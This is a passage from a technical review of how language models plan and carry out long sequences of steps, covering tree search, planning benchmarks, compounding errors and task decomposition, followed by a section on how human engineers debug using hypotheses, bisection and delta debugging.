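$Q(s,a)$ is the average score of the simulated futures in which the agent took action $a$ in state $s$. $N(s)$ is the number of times the simulations have reached that state, $N(s,a)$ is the number of times they took that action there, and $c$ is a constant, here 1.4. The first term is larger for actions that have turned out well, and the second is larger for actions that FLARE has rarely tried. A language model gives each simulated future a single score, which counts towards every action in it. The agent then takes one real step, choosing the action with the highest $Q$, and repeats the process.

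FLARE raised average accuracy across four models and two agent designs from 59.8% to 71.8% on the question set where the greedy agents did worst. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, did better with FLARE than GPT-4o did without it in five of six comparisons. However, these are older models that were not trained to write long chains of thought, and such training may make some of the search unnecessary. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, FLARE raised a standard agent's success rate from 61.3% to 77.8%. An agent trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4%, a difference of about one task out of 200.

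### The price of simulating the future

Each of FLARE's 16 simulations may need one model call to propose actions and another to score the result, so a decision can take up to 32 calls, while a simple step-by-step agent makes one. FLARE avoids some of these calls by reusing scores from similar futures it evaluated earlier, which cut its token use from 34,000 to 21,000 with no loss of accuracy. Wang and colleagues found that limiting the number of candidate actions saved even more tokens, since FLARE needed 61,000 to do equally well without the limit.

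FLARE also needs a way to predict the result of each action. The database made this easy, because following a link always has the same result. A coding agent could make similar predictions by applying a patch to a copy of the program and running the tests, but every simulated step would require a test run as well as the model calls.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the step that looks best turns out to be a mistake. Otani and colleagues used two of the same question sets and found no consistent accuracy advantage for planning one step at a time over planning in full. If choosing one step at a time were a serious handicap on those questions, the agents that wrote a complete plan first should have been more accurate, especially on questions with long chains of dependent steps.

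Otani and colleagues checked for this by representing each question as a network of tool calls. For example, an agent needs four calls to find out whether Google or Instagram's parent company has more employees. It looks up Google, looks up Instagram, follows the link from Instagram to its parent company, and compares the numbers. The longest chain, from Instagram to the comparison, has three calls, so the depth is three. The breadth is four calls divided by three, or 1.33. The two kinds of agent were about equally accurate at every depth and breadth.

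This result suggests that on well-defined lookups, a capable model that takes one step at a time doesn't often make a choice it can't recover from. It doesn't refute Wang and colleagues, because writing a full plan differs from simulating alternatives and comparing their outcomes. Otani and colleagues also used newer models, and their one-step agent could read each result before choosing its next step.

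### From "language models can't plan" to 245 solved tasks

Solving a planning problem means finding a complete sequence of actions, chosen from a given set, that leads from a starting situation to a goal. Researchers usually write such problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A delivery problem in PDDL lists the trucks, packages and cities, and specifies what must be true before each action and what the action changes. A program can then check any proposed plan step by step. The usual baseline is a classical planner, a search program that doesn't use a language model.

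Valmeekam and colleagues reported in 2023 that the language models of the time couldn't reliably solve even simple planning problems, and that replacing meaningful names with random strings made them fail almost completely. In a 2024 position paper, Kambhampati and colleagues concluded that language models can't plan, although they can help a planning program. In Chen and colleagues' summary, the argument is that a system that produces text one token at a time can't do the systematic search and backtracking that planning requires. That argument is weaker for reasoning models, which can write that a line of reasoning fails and return to an earlier point.

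The first reasoning models still struggled with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player must push boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) cites a success rate of 10–12% for OpenAI's o1-preview alone and about 43% with an external planner.

Results were worse on the 8-puzzle, a sliding puzzle with eight numbered tiles and one gap in a three-by-three frame. In a 2025 test, four models working without tools often made impossible moves because they lost track of the board. When a separate program gave them only the valid moves to choose from, none of them solved any puzzles. They went in loops or made moves that brought them no closer to the goal. The puzzle is hard for a player who always picks the move that looks best at the moment, because a solution often has to push a tile out of its correct place before the others can get past.

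Monti and colleagues tested models on an almost trivial version of Sokoban. Each map is a corridor one square wide, with the player at one end, the goal at the other and a box in between, so the only solution is to keep walking in the same direction. DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss-120B mostly solved short corridors, but their accuracy fell once the solution was longer than about 25 moves. The paper's abstract describes this as a fundamental constraint on forward planning.

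But a corridor requires no planning. The hard part is counting the identical characters in the map and writing that many moves, and Monti and colleagues think miscounting is the main cause of the errors. In a further experiment that supports this explanation, they gave GPT-5-mini a classical planner, so that it only had to describe the map in PDDL. Accuracy improved only modestly. The model wrote invalid PDDL in only seven of 320 runs. More often, it described a corridor of the wrong length, and the planner correctly solved for that length instead.

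The strongest opposing result comes from Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, whose current version includes the 2026 model Gemini 3.1 Pro. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 for each of eight kinds of problem from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Many were far larger than those in earlier tests. The block-stacking tasks in PlanBench, a problem set often used to test language models, have at most five blocks and solutions of at most 16 steps. The new tasks had up to 477 blocks and solutions of over 1,000 steps.

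Each model got one attempt per task, with no tools. A separate program checked every plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task.

| System | Tasks solved, original names | Tasks solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best classical planner | 234 | 234 |

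Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 tasks out of 360, with a single attempt at each, is too small to show that it plans better than the specialised program. The program also needs far less computation, since it runs on one processor core and typically finishes within seconds. Still, a general-purpose language model matched it on large problems, which the models in the 2023 studies did not do.

### Why these tests disagree

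Later results differ from the early ones mostly because the models are newer. GPT-4.1 (April 2025 version) and GPT-5 (August 2025 version) received the same tasks and instructions. GPT-4.1 solved 20 tasks and GPT-5 solved 205. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5 probably did better because it was trained on problems that require reasoning.

Model age can't explain the whole difference, because DeepSeek R1 solved 157 of the competition tasks, ten of them in Sokoban with the full rules, yet failed on long corridors with a single box. The format of the problem is a more likely reason. Monti and colleagues drew their corridors with keyboard characters, so the model had to count a long run of identical symbols. A PDDL file names each object and lists how the objects relate, so there is much less to count. The corridor results also depended on the map's direction. Even with the planner's help, GPT-5-mini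 had more trouble with vertical corridors than with horizontal ones, although the puzzle is the same.

Access to tools doesn't explain the conflict. Models without tools got the best result, and adding a good planner did not eliminate the corridor errors.

Random names test whether a model is relying on what words like "truck" and "load" suggest. This matters less with each generation. DeepSeek R1 lost 41% of its solved tasks when the names disappeared, GPT-5 lost 26%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 6%. It is possible that Gemini had simply seen the same kinds of problem in training and saw through the disguise. Its reasoning often identified four of the eight kinds, including Sokoban, from their structure alone, and never identified the other four. But it lost seven tasks in each group, so recognising the problem doesn't seem to have helped much. (Chen and colleagues list the older Gemini 2.5 Pro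 among the models that return only summaries of their reasoning. If the same is true of 3.1 Pro, it may have recognised more than it showed.)

The tests also differ in how much lookahead they need, and a long plan doesn't always need much. GPT-5 produced one valid plan of 1,729 steps for an elevator that takes passengers to their floors. An elevator can serve its passengers one at a time, without considering later ones. For the block-stacking tasks, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from the bottom up. These plans are evidence that the models know a good procedure and can carry it out over many steps.

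Sokoban is a better test of lookahead, because a box pushed into a corner can't be moved out. Of the 45 Sokoban tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 solved 15 each, and Scorpion Maidu solved 22. Gemini also trailed Scorpion Maidu 16 to 31 on tasks that involve coordinating several planetary rovers. It made up the difference on more repetitive tasks, such as preparing sandwiches for children with allergies, where it led 44 to 23. So Gemini's overall tie with Scorpion Maidu hides a weakness on at least one kind of problem where early mistakes are permanent. Debugging has fewer such mistakes, because an agent working on a copy of the code can undo a bad edit and run the tests again.

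## Why long sequences of simple steps go wrong

GPT-5 wrote a valid elevator plan of 1,729 steps, while other reasoning models miscounted in corridors of just over 25 identical moves. Both tasks need little lookahead, but the model has to carry out many simple steps without error, and even a small chance of error at each step adds up over hundreds of steps.

### The arithmetic of small errors

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and a single wrong step spoils the result. It gets two steps right with probability $p \times p$, and $n$ steps right with probability $p^n$. To find the length at which its success rate has dropped to $s$, set $p^n = s$ and take logarithms:

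$$n \ln p = \ln s, \qquad n = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Accuracy per step | Steps at a 50% success rate | Steps at a 90% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 |

Raising a model's accuracy on single steps from 99% to 99.9% makes the sequence it can complete ten times as long, though the improvement looks tiny on a test of single steps. The table also shows that a model that completes 69 steps half the time can complete only about ten if it has to succeed nine times in ten.

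The formula assumes that an error at one step doesn't change the odds of an error at another, that $p$ is the same at every step, and that nobody repairs errors. The last assumption often fails in programming. If tests catch nine errors out of ten and the model redoes those steps, an error rate of 1% drops to about 0.1%, and the 69 steps increase to nearly 700.

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) made an early version of this argument, that early errors spread through the rest of a calculation and transformers might therefore be inherently limited on problems with many steps. GPT-4 got only 59% of multiplications of two three-digit numbers right. After the researchers trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications, it was nearly perfect on the sizes it had seen but failed on larger ones, even when its training examples included the working.

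A second proposed explanation is that the models had memorised pieces of calculations and never learned the procedure. This has little to do with errors adding up. A model that hasn't learned to carry a digit will fail on a larger multiplication even if it makes no mistakes in the steps it has learned. To measure execution alone, a test has to make sure that the model has the correct procedure.

### Following a plan that someone else has made

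*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* tests how well models execute a long series of steps by having them keep a running total. The model gets a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn the researchers name a word, and the model looks up its number and adds it to the total. If "apple" is 45 and "river" is −12, the total after both is 33. The list supplies the knowledge the task needs and the sequence of words supplies the plan, so the model only has to carry out the steps.

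The researchers first tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, one word per turn, without written reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first word. Yet by turn 15, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs. If $p$ were constant, its accuracy per step would be at most about 95.5%. Its accuracy on the first word was higher than that, so it must have dropped in later turns.

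The researchers scored each addition separately, counting it as correct if it followed from the model's previous total, even when that total was wrong. By this measure too, the models got worse as the run went on.

One possible reason accuracy falls over a long run is that the text gets longer and harder to use. Another is that the model's earlier mistakes, which remain in the text, lead it to make more. To separate the two, the researchers rewrote the history of a run so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With a flawless history, accuracy was still lower than at the start, so length does some harm. But accuracy fell further with every increase in the share of wrong answers. The researchers call this second effect self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue a text in the most likely way, and the likely continuation of a text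 full of errors includes more errors.

For very large models, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, length itself did almost no harm over 100 turns, but earlier mistakes still made later ones more likely. The same effect appeared in more realistic agent tests, including ALFWorld, the text game about household chores.

Self-conditioning can't reduce the chance of a flawless run, because the model has no errors to copy until it makes its first one. After that, self-conditioning turns one mistake into several, which is still a serious problem in tasks that allow repairs, such as debugging.

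Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing didn't have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models more toward correct results than likely continuations. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, which may help because the model then works out each turn afresh. For the models without written reasoning, deleting the earlier history also helped, but telling them to check their own answers didn't fully solve the problem.

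Written reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in a single turn. The researchers measured the most words a model could add up in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't get past six. With it, DeepSeek R1 passed 100, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. (The GPT-5 figure is from the ICLR 2026 version of the paper; an earlier version reported over 1,000.) If $p$ were constant, GPT-5 would make about one error in 10,000 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet about one in 2,000.

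A model can add numbers in any order or in groups, so it doesn't strictly need 2,176 steps that each depend on the last. The researchers acknowledge this, and they regard success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks, which involve many more kinds of action that a model can get wrong.

### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

Much of this work is a response to *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple. The study tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of $n$ disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves. In Checkers Jumping, $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers in a row swap sides, which takes at least $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves. The other two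 puzzles involve stacking blocks and ferrying pairs of people across a river.

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini. Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on small puzzles, but reasoning models did better on medium ones. Accuracy fell to zero for both beyond a certain size, which varied with the model and the puzzle. Near that point the reasoning models began to write less, although most of them were far below their length limit. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving skills that generalise.

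Part of the collapse comes from measuring puzzle size in disks, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A model with a constant accuracy of 99.5% per move would solve 73% of puzzles with six disks, 53% with seven, 28% with eight, 8% with nine and under 1% with ten. Even though its accuracy per move stays the same, a graph of these results would look as if the model suddenly lost the ability to reason at around eight disks.

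Critics also objected that the models ran out of room to write their answers. Claude and DeepSeek could produce up to 64,000 tokens, so at roughly ten tokens a move, a full solution would no longer fit at 13 disks, which need 8,191 moves. That limit could explain failures on the largest puzzles, but not Claude's failures at eight disks, where the 255 moves would take about 2,500 tokens.

Another objection was that some of the river puzzles had no solution. Shojaee and colleagues used a three-person boat whenever there were more than three pairs, and it is known that such a boat can't get more than five pairs across. A model can't be faulted for failing the impossible ones, but the objection doesn't affect the other puzzles.

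The most important reply is that the models knew what to do and slipped while doing it. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* points out that they followed the correct plan for many moves before going wrong. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, a paper from EPFL and Apple itself, also put such failures down to execution. They cite a reply by Opus and Lawsen, who reported that the same models could write a short Python program that prints the whole solution. (This is slightly weaker evidence than it sounds, since the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and the models may have remembered the program.)

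Both sides cite an experiment in which Shojaee and colleagues put the solution method in the prompt and the models hardly improved. This result fits better with trouble carrying out a plan than with the lack of one, since giving the models a plan should have helped if they were failing for lack of it. Shojaee and colleagues took the result as a further failure because the models couldn't use an explicit algorithm.

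The drop in written reasoning is harder to explain this way, because miscopying a disk wouldn't by itself make a model stop early. The model may stop because the list of moves is so long, or because it has lost track of the solution, and the token counts don't show which. These models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones have produced valid plans of over 1,000 steps for planning-competition tasks.

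### How accuracy falls in practice

If $p$ is constant, a model that succeeds 78% of the time at ten steps should succeed $0.78^3$, or 47%, of the time at 30 steps, and $0.78^5$, or 29%, at 50. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) measured GPT-4o at these lengths in *The Deterministic Horizon* and found that it did much worse than this.

Their main task gives the model a row of 8, 12 or 16 items and a target order. The model may only swap neighbours, and it has to list swaps that produce the target. The length of a puzzle is the smallest number of swaps that solves it. To fit the results, Guo and colleagues let the error rate grow with each step $d$:

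$$\epsilon(d) = \epsilon_0 + \gamma \frac{d}{L_{\text{eff}}}$$

Here $\epsilon_0$ is the starting error rate, and $\gamma / L_{\text{eff}}$ is how much it rises per step. For GPT-4o they estimate 2% and 0.1 percentage points, so by step 30 the model gets one step in 20 wrong. Adding up these errors over $m$ steps gives

$$P(\text{all correct}) \le \exp\left(-m\epsilon_0 - \frac{\gamma\, m(m+1)}{2L_{\text{eff}}}\right)$$

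| Steps | GPT-4o's accuracy | Predicted with constant $p$ | Predicted with growing error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 78% | 78% | 77% |
| 30 | 34% | 47% | 34% |
| 50 | under 10% | 29% | 10% |

The last column fits well partly because Guo and colleagues fitted its two parameters to these data. But the gap between the two middle columns is real, and a mixture of easy and hard puzzles can't explain it. In a mixture, the model would stay correct longest on the easy puzzles, so accuracy would fall more slowly than a constant $p$ predicts.

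Some of the extra errors could come from the length of the row rather than the number of steps already taken. A row of eight items can never be more than 28 swaps away from a target order, since there are only 28 pairs to put right. All the puzzles of 30 steps or more must therefore use rows of 12 or 16, and a longer row is probably harder to update correctly.

Guo and colleagues blame attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on earlier ones. They argue that as the reasoning gets longer, attention spreads more thinly and the model has more trouble retrieving the exact current state. In five open models, attention spread out with each step, and accuracy was lower where attention was more spread out (correlations of −0.68 to −0.74). But both change with length, so they would be correlated even if neither caused the other. The researchers estimate that the spreading they measured explains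 only about 11% of the growth in errors. The rest would have to come from a decline in attention to the key tokens, which they didn't measure directly.

Accuracy fell to 50% at between 19 and 31 steps across the 12 models. The best model, o3-mini, reached 31, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 27. These figures are far below GPT-5's 2,176 additions, but a row of 16 items is much more to keep track of than a single total, and the models also had to find the swaps themselves.

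In other tests, $p$ is closer to constant. *seqBench* (2025) found that success fell exponentially with the length of the solution, as it would if errors were roughly independent. At the rates of decline it found, Gemini 2.5 Flash would succeed half the time at about 59 steps, and Llama 3.2 3B at about one step.

Chapra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*, fitted a constant $p$ to five non-reasoning models on three tasks of 5 to 50 steps. The fit was very good when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to keep track of seven variables. A $p$ of 0.987 predicts 94% at five steps and 52% at 50, and the model scored 98% and 55%. Chapra and colleagues also report a good fit on a second task, rotating and shifting a three-by-three grid, but their figures for Claude are less convincing. The fitted $p$ of 0.929 predicts 48% at ten steps and 3% at 50, while the model scored 25% and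 10%.

In the third task, ten people form alliances and rivalries, and each new alliance or rivalry can imply others. The best model's estimated 50% length was only 4.7 steps, but one step can change the relationships within up to 45 pairs of people, so it involves far more work than a step in the other tasks. The step counts in these results depend a lot on what the researchers count as one step.

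Averaging over models also changes the shape of the curve. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on following written arithmetic procedures. Average accuracy was 63% with five steps and 20% with 95. If a single model with a constant $p$ scored 63% at five steps, it would score practically zero at 95. The average stays higher because the stronger models still succeed on procedures that are too long for the weaker ones.

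Counting errors follow a different pattern, in which models are exact up to some length and then fail abruptly. Dai and Fan (2026), in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, asked over 100 model variants how many times a letter appeared in a list of identical letters. Once the list was too long for a model, it often answered with a round number such as 500 or 1,000, which could be far from the correct count. If the errors came from independent slips, the first wrong answers would have been off by only one or two. Extra reasoning tokens helped little.

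So $p^n$ is a useful first estimate, but a developer can't reliably predict how a model will do at 100 steps from how it does at ten.

### Handing exact work to a tool

When Guo and colleagues gave the models a program that solves the swapping puzzle by search, accuracy on puzzles of more than 20 steps rose from 17–42% to 76–94%. The program was always right, and the remaining failures came from the models formatting the request badly or miscopying the result.

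The other changes they tried helped much less. Encouraging the models to reason for longer added about one percentage point, giving them the length of the shortest solution added about six, and extra training on 5,000 ideal solutions added 0.9. Guo and colleagues take the training result as support for a limit in the architecture that training can't remove. But the result comes from one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and they accept that settling the question would require larger models and more data.

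The comparison also somewhat overstates the tool's benefit, because the program does the entire job, including finding the swaps and keeping track of the row. Guo and colleagues report similar gains on 500 real multi-file bug-finding tasks, where GPT-4o's score rose from 24% to 86%, but they offer these results only as a check on consistency. A bug in real code rarely comes with a program guaranteed to find it.

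A coding agent's most useful exact tool is usually the code itself, since the agent can run a function and print the result instead of working it out line by line. In the slides for their conference talk, Guo and colleagues recommend delegating to a tool by default past about 20 exact steps, and list tracing a program's state among the tasks to delegate.

### Splitting a task, and splitting it too finely

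When no tool is available, a developer can split a long task among many short model calls. Pushkin and Abbé tested this on the Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping, with the solution method in the prompt. The most extreme version uses a fresh call for each move, which sees the current position but not the earlier moves. The model can't see its earlier mistakes, so self-conditioning can't occur, and the text stays short. This generally worked better than having the model write the whole solution at once.

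It has an obvious weakness. If one call returns a wrong position, the next call has no way to know, and simply continues from there. The usual remedy is to ask several times at each step and take a vote. Suppose the vote continues until one answer leads by $k$, and each attempt is wrong with probability $q$. If the wrong attempts all give the same answer, that answer wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-q}{q}\right)^k}$$

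At $q = 0.08$ and $k = 3$, the error rate after voting is about 0.07%, so voting removes more than 99% of the errors. At $q = 0.6$ it is 77%, and raising $k$ to 6 makes it 92%. When a model is wrong more often than right and makes the same mistake each time it is wrong, more votes increase the error rate.

In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate never exceeded 8% on any move, so voting works well. Pushkin and Abbé credit *Solving a million-step LLM task with zero errors*, by Meyerson and colleagues, with a major breakthrough on this puzzle using a similar method. In Checkers Jumping, by contrast, o4-mini had almost no trouble with most moves but was wrong more than half the time on a few. Its typical mistake was to leave out one red checker from a long run of them when writing out the new position. Different models had trouble with different moves, so these aren't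 simply the hardest moves in the puzzle.

Pushkin and Abbé suggest that numbering the checkers might help, although they didn't test it. Other studies offer a little support. On 15-step versions of the alliance puzzle, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved none of 20 with the standard instructions and 20% when Chapra and colleagues labelled each person's position. Long runs of identical symbols also caused the trouble in the Sokoban corridors and in Dai and Fan's counting test.

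LEAD, the remedy that Pushkin and Abbé did test, gives the model back a little context. At each move, it first samples several independent answers from the model based on the current position alone. If they all agree, it accepts the move. If not, it has the model write out the next eight moves, once from the current position and once from the previous one. It discards any sequence that contradicts the moves already accepted, and repeats this until one answer for the disputed move has appeared three more times than any other.

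This works because a move can be hard when the model starts with it but easy when it follows other moves in a sequence. With 15 checkers a side, GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right half the time when it started there, 74% of the time when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two moves earlier. Correct earlier moves seem to help in the same way that earlier errors hurt.

| o4-mini on Checkers Jumping | $n$ = 11 (143 moves) | $n$ = 12 (168 moves) | $n$ = 13 (195 moves) |
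|---|---|---|---|
| One call per move, with voting | 76% | 16% | 0% |
| LEAD | 100% | 56% | 76% |
| LEAD without the eight-move lookahead | 100% | 32% | 28% |
| LEAD with the current position as the only starting point | 96% | 4% | 0% |

In Lookahead-Enhanced Atomic Decomposition (LEAD), looking ahead mattered less than having more than one starting point. At $n = 13$, o4-mini used about 7 million tokens per solution with LEAD, compared with 1.5 million with plain voting.

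These puzzles are unusually easy to divide, because the current position contains everything the next move depends on. A single file of code rarely contains everything an edit to it depends on. If an agent gives a fresh call only the invoice module, nothing in the input shows that the price module now returns cents. Every such call could make the same mistake, and a vote among ten of them would then approve the wrong patch.

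## How engineers debug, compared with a coding agent's loop

An engineer who sees an invoice of €2,000 for a €20 book guesses at a cause, checks the guess, and uses the result to choose the next check, without planning the complete route to the root cause. A coding agent works in a similar loop. How much either gains from thinking several steps ahead depends on how much effort each check takes and how much it reveals.

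### A failing program as a natural phenomenon

*Scientific Debugging*, a chapter of Zeller's textbook *Why Programs Fail*, adapts the scientific method to debugging. It assumes that the engineer has already reproduced the failure and simplified it. She observes the failure and forms a hypothesis about its cause that fits everything she has seen so far. She then uses the hypothesis to predict something she hasn't yet observed, and runs an experiment to check. If the prediction holds, she refines the hypothesis, and if it doesn't, she looks for a different one. When she can't refine the hypothesis any further, it becomes her diagnosis, which explains the failure and predicts that a particular change will remove it. She then patches the program and tests it again.

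Zeller's example is a small sorting program that receives the numbers 11 and 14 and prints 0 and 11. The engineer finds that the sorting function gets a list length of 3, although there are only two numbers. To check whether this causes the failure, she pauses the program in a debugger (a tool for stopping and inspecting a running program), changes the 3 to a 2, and resumes the program, which then prints 11 and 14.

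The engineer has to finish by removing the suspected cause and checking that the failure disappears, because a wrong value near a failure might have nothing to do with it. *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* (Cleve and Zeller, 2000) argues that analysing a program can rule out a cause, but only a test can prove one.

In the online shop, suppose the price of the book passes through eight stages on its way to the invoice: the database record, the price module, a store of recent prices, the discount rules, the order total, the currency conversion, the rounding in the invoice module, and the print template. The customer ordered one book in euros with no discount, so the value should be 20 throughout. Any of the eight stages could have multiplied it by a hundred. Zeller recommends keeping a logbook, and here the engineer's might look like this:

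| Hypothesis | Prediction | Experiment | Observation | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fault is in the last four stages | The value is 20 after the discount rules | Print it there | 2000 | Rejected |
| The fault is in the recent-price store or the discount rules | The value is 20 when it leaves the price module | Print it there | 2000 | Rejected |
| The fault is in the price module | The database record contains 20 | Read the record | 20 | Confirmed |
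| The price module's output causes the failure | Changing it to 20 corrects both the invoice and the card charge | Change it in the debugger | As predicted | Confirmed |

The first three experiments leave one possible cause, and the fourth confirms it. The last prediction includes the card charge because the easy fix, patching the invoice module, would correct only the invoice.

The engineer can't determine from any of these experiments whether the price module should return euros, because that depends on what its developer intended. The developer may have switched to cents deliberately, perhaps to avoid rounding errors. In that case, the right fix is to update every module that uses the price.

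### Halving the suspects

Each of the first three experiments cut the number of suspects in half, from eight to four to two to one. In general, halving $n$ equally likely suspects takes $\log_2 n$ runs, rounded up. If the engineer instead patches one suspect at a time and reruns the program, she is equally likely to succeed on any try from the first to the last, so the average number of tries is

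$$\frac{1 + 2 + \cdots + n}{n} = \frac{n+1}{2}$$

With eight suspects, that is 4.5 tries instead of three runs. With 1,024 suspects, it is about 512 tries instead of ten runs.

The difference comes from how much each experiment reveals. If an experiment has two possible results, and one of them has probability $p$, the information it is expected to provide, in bits, is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

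Finding the right suspect among eight equally likely ones takes three bits of information. An experiment that splits them evenly has $p = 1/2$ and provides one bit, while a patch to one of them has $p = 1/8$ and provides about 0.54 bits.

Here the engineer only needs to compare the possible results of each experiment she could run next and pick the experiment that splits the suspects most evenly. She can't do better by planning all three experiments in advance, because two yes-or-no results can distinguish at most four cases.

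Halving works on the invoice because the price passes through the stages in a fixed order. It also works on a program's version history, which is ordered too, and programmers call this search bisection. If the shop printed correct invoices eight changes ago, three test runs will identify the change that broke them.

Someone or something also has to recognise when a value is wrong. Zeller describes an older method called algorithmic debugging, in which the programmer tells a tool whether each intermediate result is correct and the tool uses the answers to locate the fault. A programmer can easily check a result such as the price of a book, but Zeller points out that debugging a compiler this way might mean checking four megabytes of machine code.

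### A search that plans nothing

Some failures occur only when two changes are combined. Suppose one developer switches the price module to cents, and another removes a check that would have rejected any book costing more than €500. The shop issues the wrong invoice only if both changes are present, so if an engineer splits the version's changes in half and tests each half separately, both halves may pass.

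Delta debugging, the method that Cleve and Zeller describe, can deal with such cases. It starts from a version that works and a set of changes that makes it fail, and runs an automated test on different subsets of the changes. Each test has one of three results: the failure occurs, it doesn't occur, or the test is unresolved, for example because the program won't compile. The procedure is as follows:

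1. Split the changes into two groups and test each group. If one fails, continue with that group alone.
2. If no group fails on its own, leave out one group at a time and test the rest. If the rest still fails, discard the group.
3. If neither step reduces the set, split it into twice as many groups and try again.
4. Stop when every group contains a single change and the procedure can't discard any of them.

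Suppose there are eight changes, and changes 3 and 6 cause the failure together. Neither half fails on its own, so the method splits the changes into four pairs. The failure still occurs without changes 1 and 2, so the method discards them. It discards 7 and 8 in the same way, then 4 and 5, leaving 3 and 6.

The final set $c$ is "1-minimal", which means that removing any single change $\delta$ stops the failure:

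$$\text{test}(c \setminus \{\delta\}) \ne \text{fail} \quad \text{for every } \delta \in c$$

Delta debugging might miss a smaller set of changes, because it doesn't try removing every combination. Trying them all would take about $2^n$ tests for $n$ changes. Delta debugging needs at most $n^2 + 3n$ tests, and only $\log_2 n$ in the best case.

Cleve and Zeller tried delta debugging on GDB, a widely used debugger, after an update of 178,000 lines had introduced a failure. They split the update into 8,721 changes. Perfect halving would have needed 14 tests, but delta debugging needed 470. At an average of 190 seconds each, they took about 25 hours. Nearly all the tests were unresolved, because a random selection of the changes rarely produced a consistent program. When the researchers grouped changes to the same function, they needed only 97 tests, which took about four hours.

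Delta debugging can also simplify a failing input. The Mozilla web browser crashed when a user printed a certain page after 95 actions, such as clicks and key presses. Delta debugging reduced the 95 actions to three, and the page from 896 lines to one. Zeller (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, reports that the whole job took 139 automated test runs, or 35 minutes on a 500 MHz PC.

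Delta debugging doesn't analyze the program or plan beyond the next test, yet it found the one change among 8,721 that caused a failure. Finding a root cause therefore doesn't always require planning several steps ahead, although this method needs a working version and a reliable automated test.

### What engineers do in practice

Few engineers keep a logbook when they debug. Perscheid and colleagues watched eight developers at four German companies during their normal work. None had formal training in debugging, but all of them formed hypotheses in their heads and tried simple experiments. Zeller compares debugging this way to playing Mastermind, the code-guessing game, without a board to record earlier guesses. He suggests starting a logbook after at most ten minutes of informal debugging.

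Engineers also tend to consider few explanations. Ko, DeLine and Venolia, in *Information Needs in Collocated Software Development Teams*, observed seventeen developers at Microsoft and found that only a few gathered more than one hypothesis at a time. Testing a hypothesis often took so much effort, and the hypothesis was so likely to be wrong, that developers stopped before finding a root cause.

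In *Using Hypotheses as a Debugging Aid*, Alaboudi and LaToza (2020) measured how good such guesses are. They gave 20 participants from a graduate software engineering course three faulty web programs of about 40 lines each. For the first seven minutes, participants could only use the program and see how it failed. They then had ten minutes to read the code and its documentation, and 20 minutes to run and edit it. They wrote down their hypotheses at each stage.

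Participants came up with a median of two hypotheses per fault. Only 11% were correct in the first stage, and 39% were correct across all three stages. Participants who had the correct hypothesis by the end of the second stage were five times as likely to repair the fault.

For some tasks, participants also received help. Showing them two possible locations of the fault, one right and one wrong, made no significant difference. Showing them two possible explanations, again one right and one wrong, made them six times as likely to succeed. Each explanation came with steps for testing it, so much of the work was already done. Knowing the location of a fault also saves little reading in a 40-line program. It would save far more in a codebase of ten thousand files, though the engineer would still have to work out what was wrong there.

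Even in a small program, finding the right code can take a lot of time. Ko, Myers and colleagues (*An Exploratory Study of How Developers Seek, Relate, and Collect Relevant Information*, 2006) recorded ten experienced Java programmers, mostly students, as they worked on an unfamiliar drawing program of 503 lines in nine files. The programmers had 70 minutes to fix three faults and add two features. On average, 88% of a programmer's searches led to nothing useful later in the task, and the programmers spent about 36% of their working time on irrelevant code.

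The searches failed largely because developers took their search terms from the symptom. In one task, the canvas was only partly painted after the window changed size. Eight of the nine developers who attempted it searched for a method with "paint" in its name, which led them to code unrelated to the fault. An engineer who searches the shop's code for "invoice" could easily make the same mistake.

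### How often engineers' own patches are wrong

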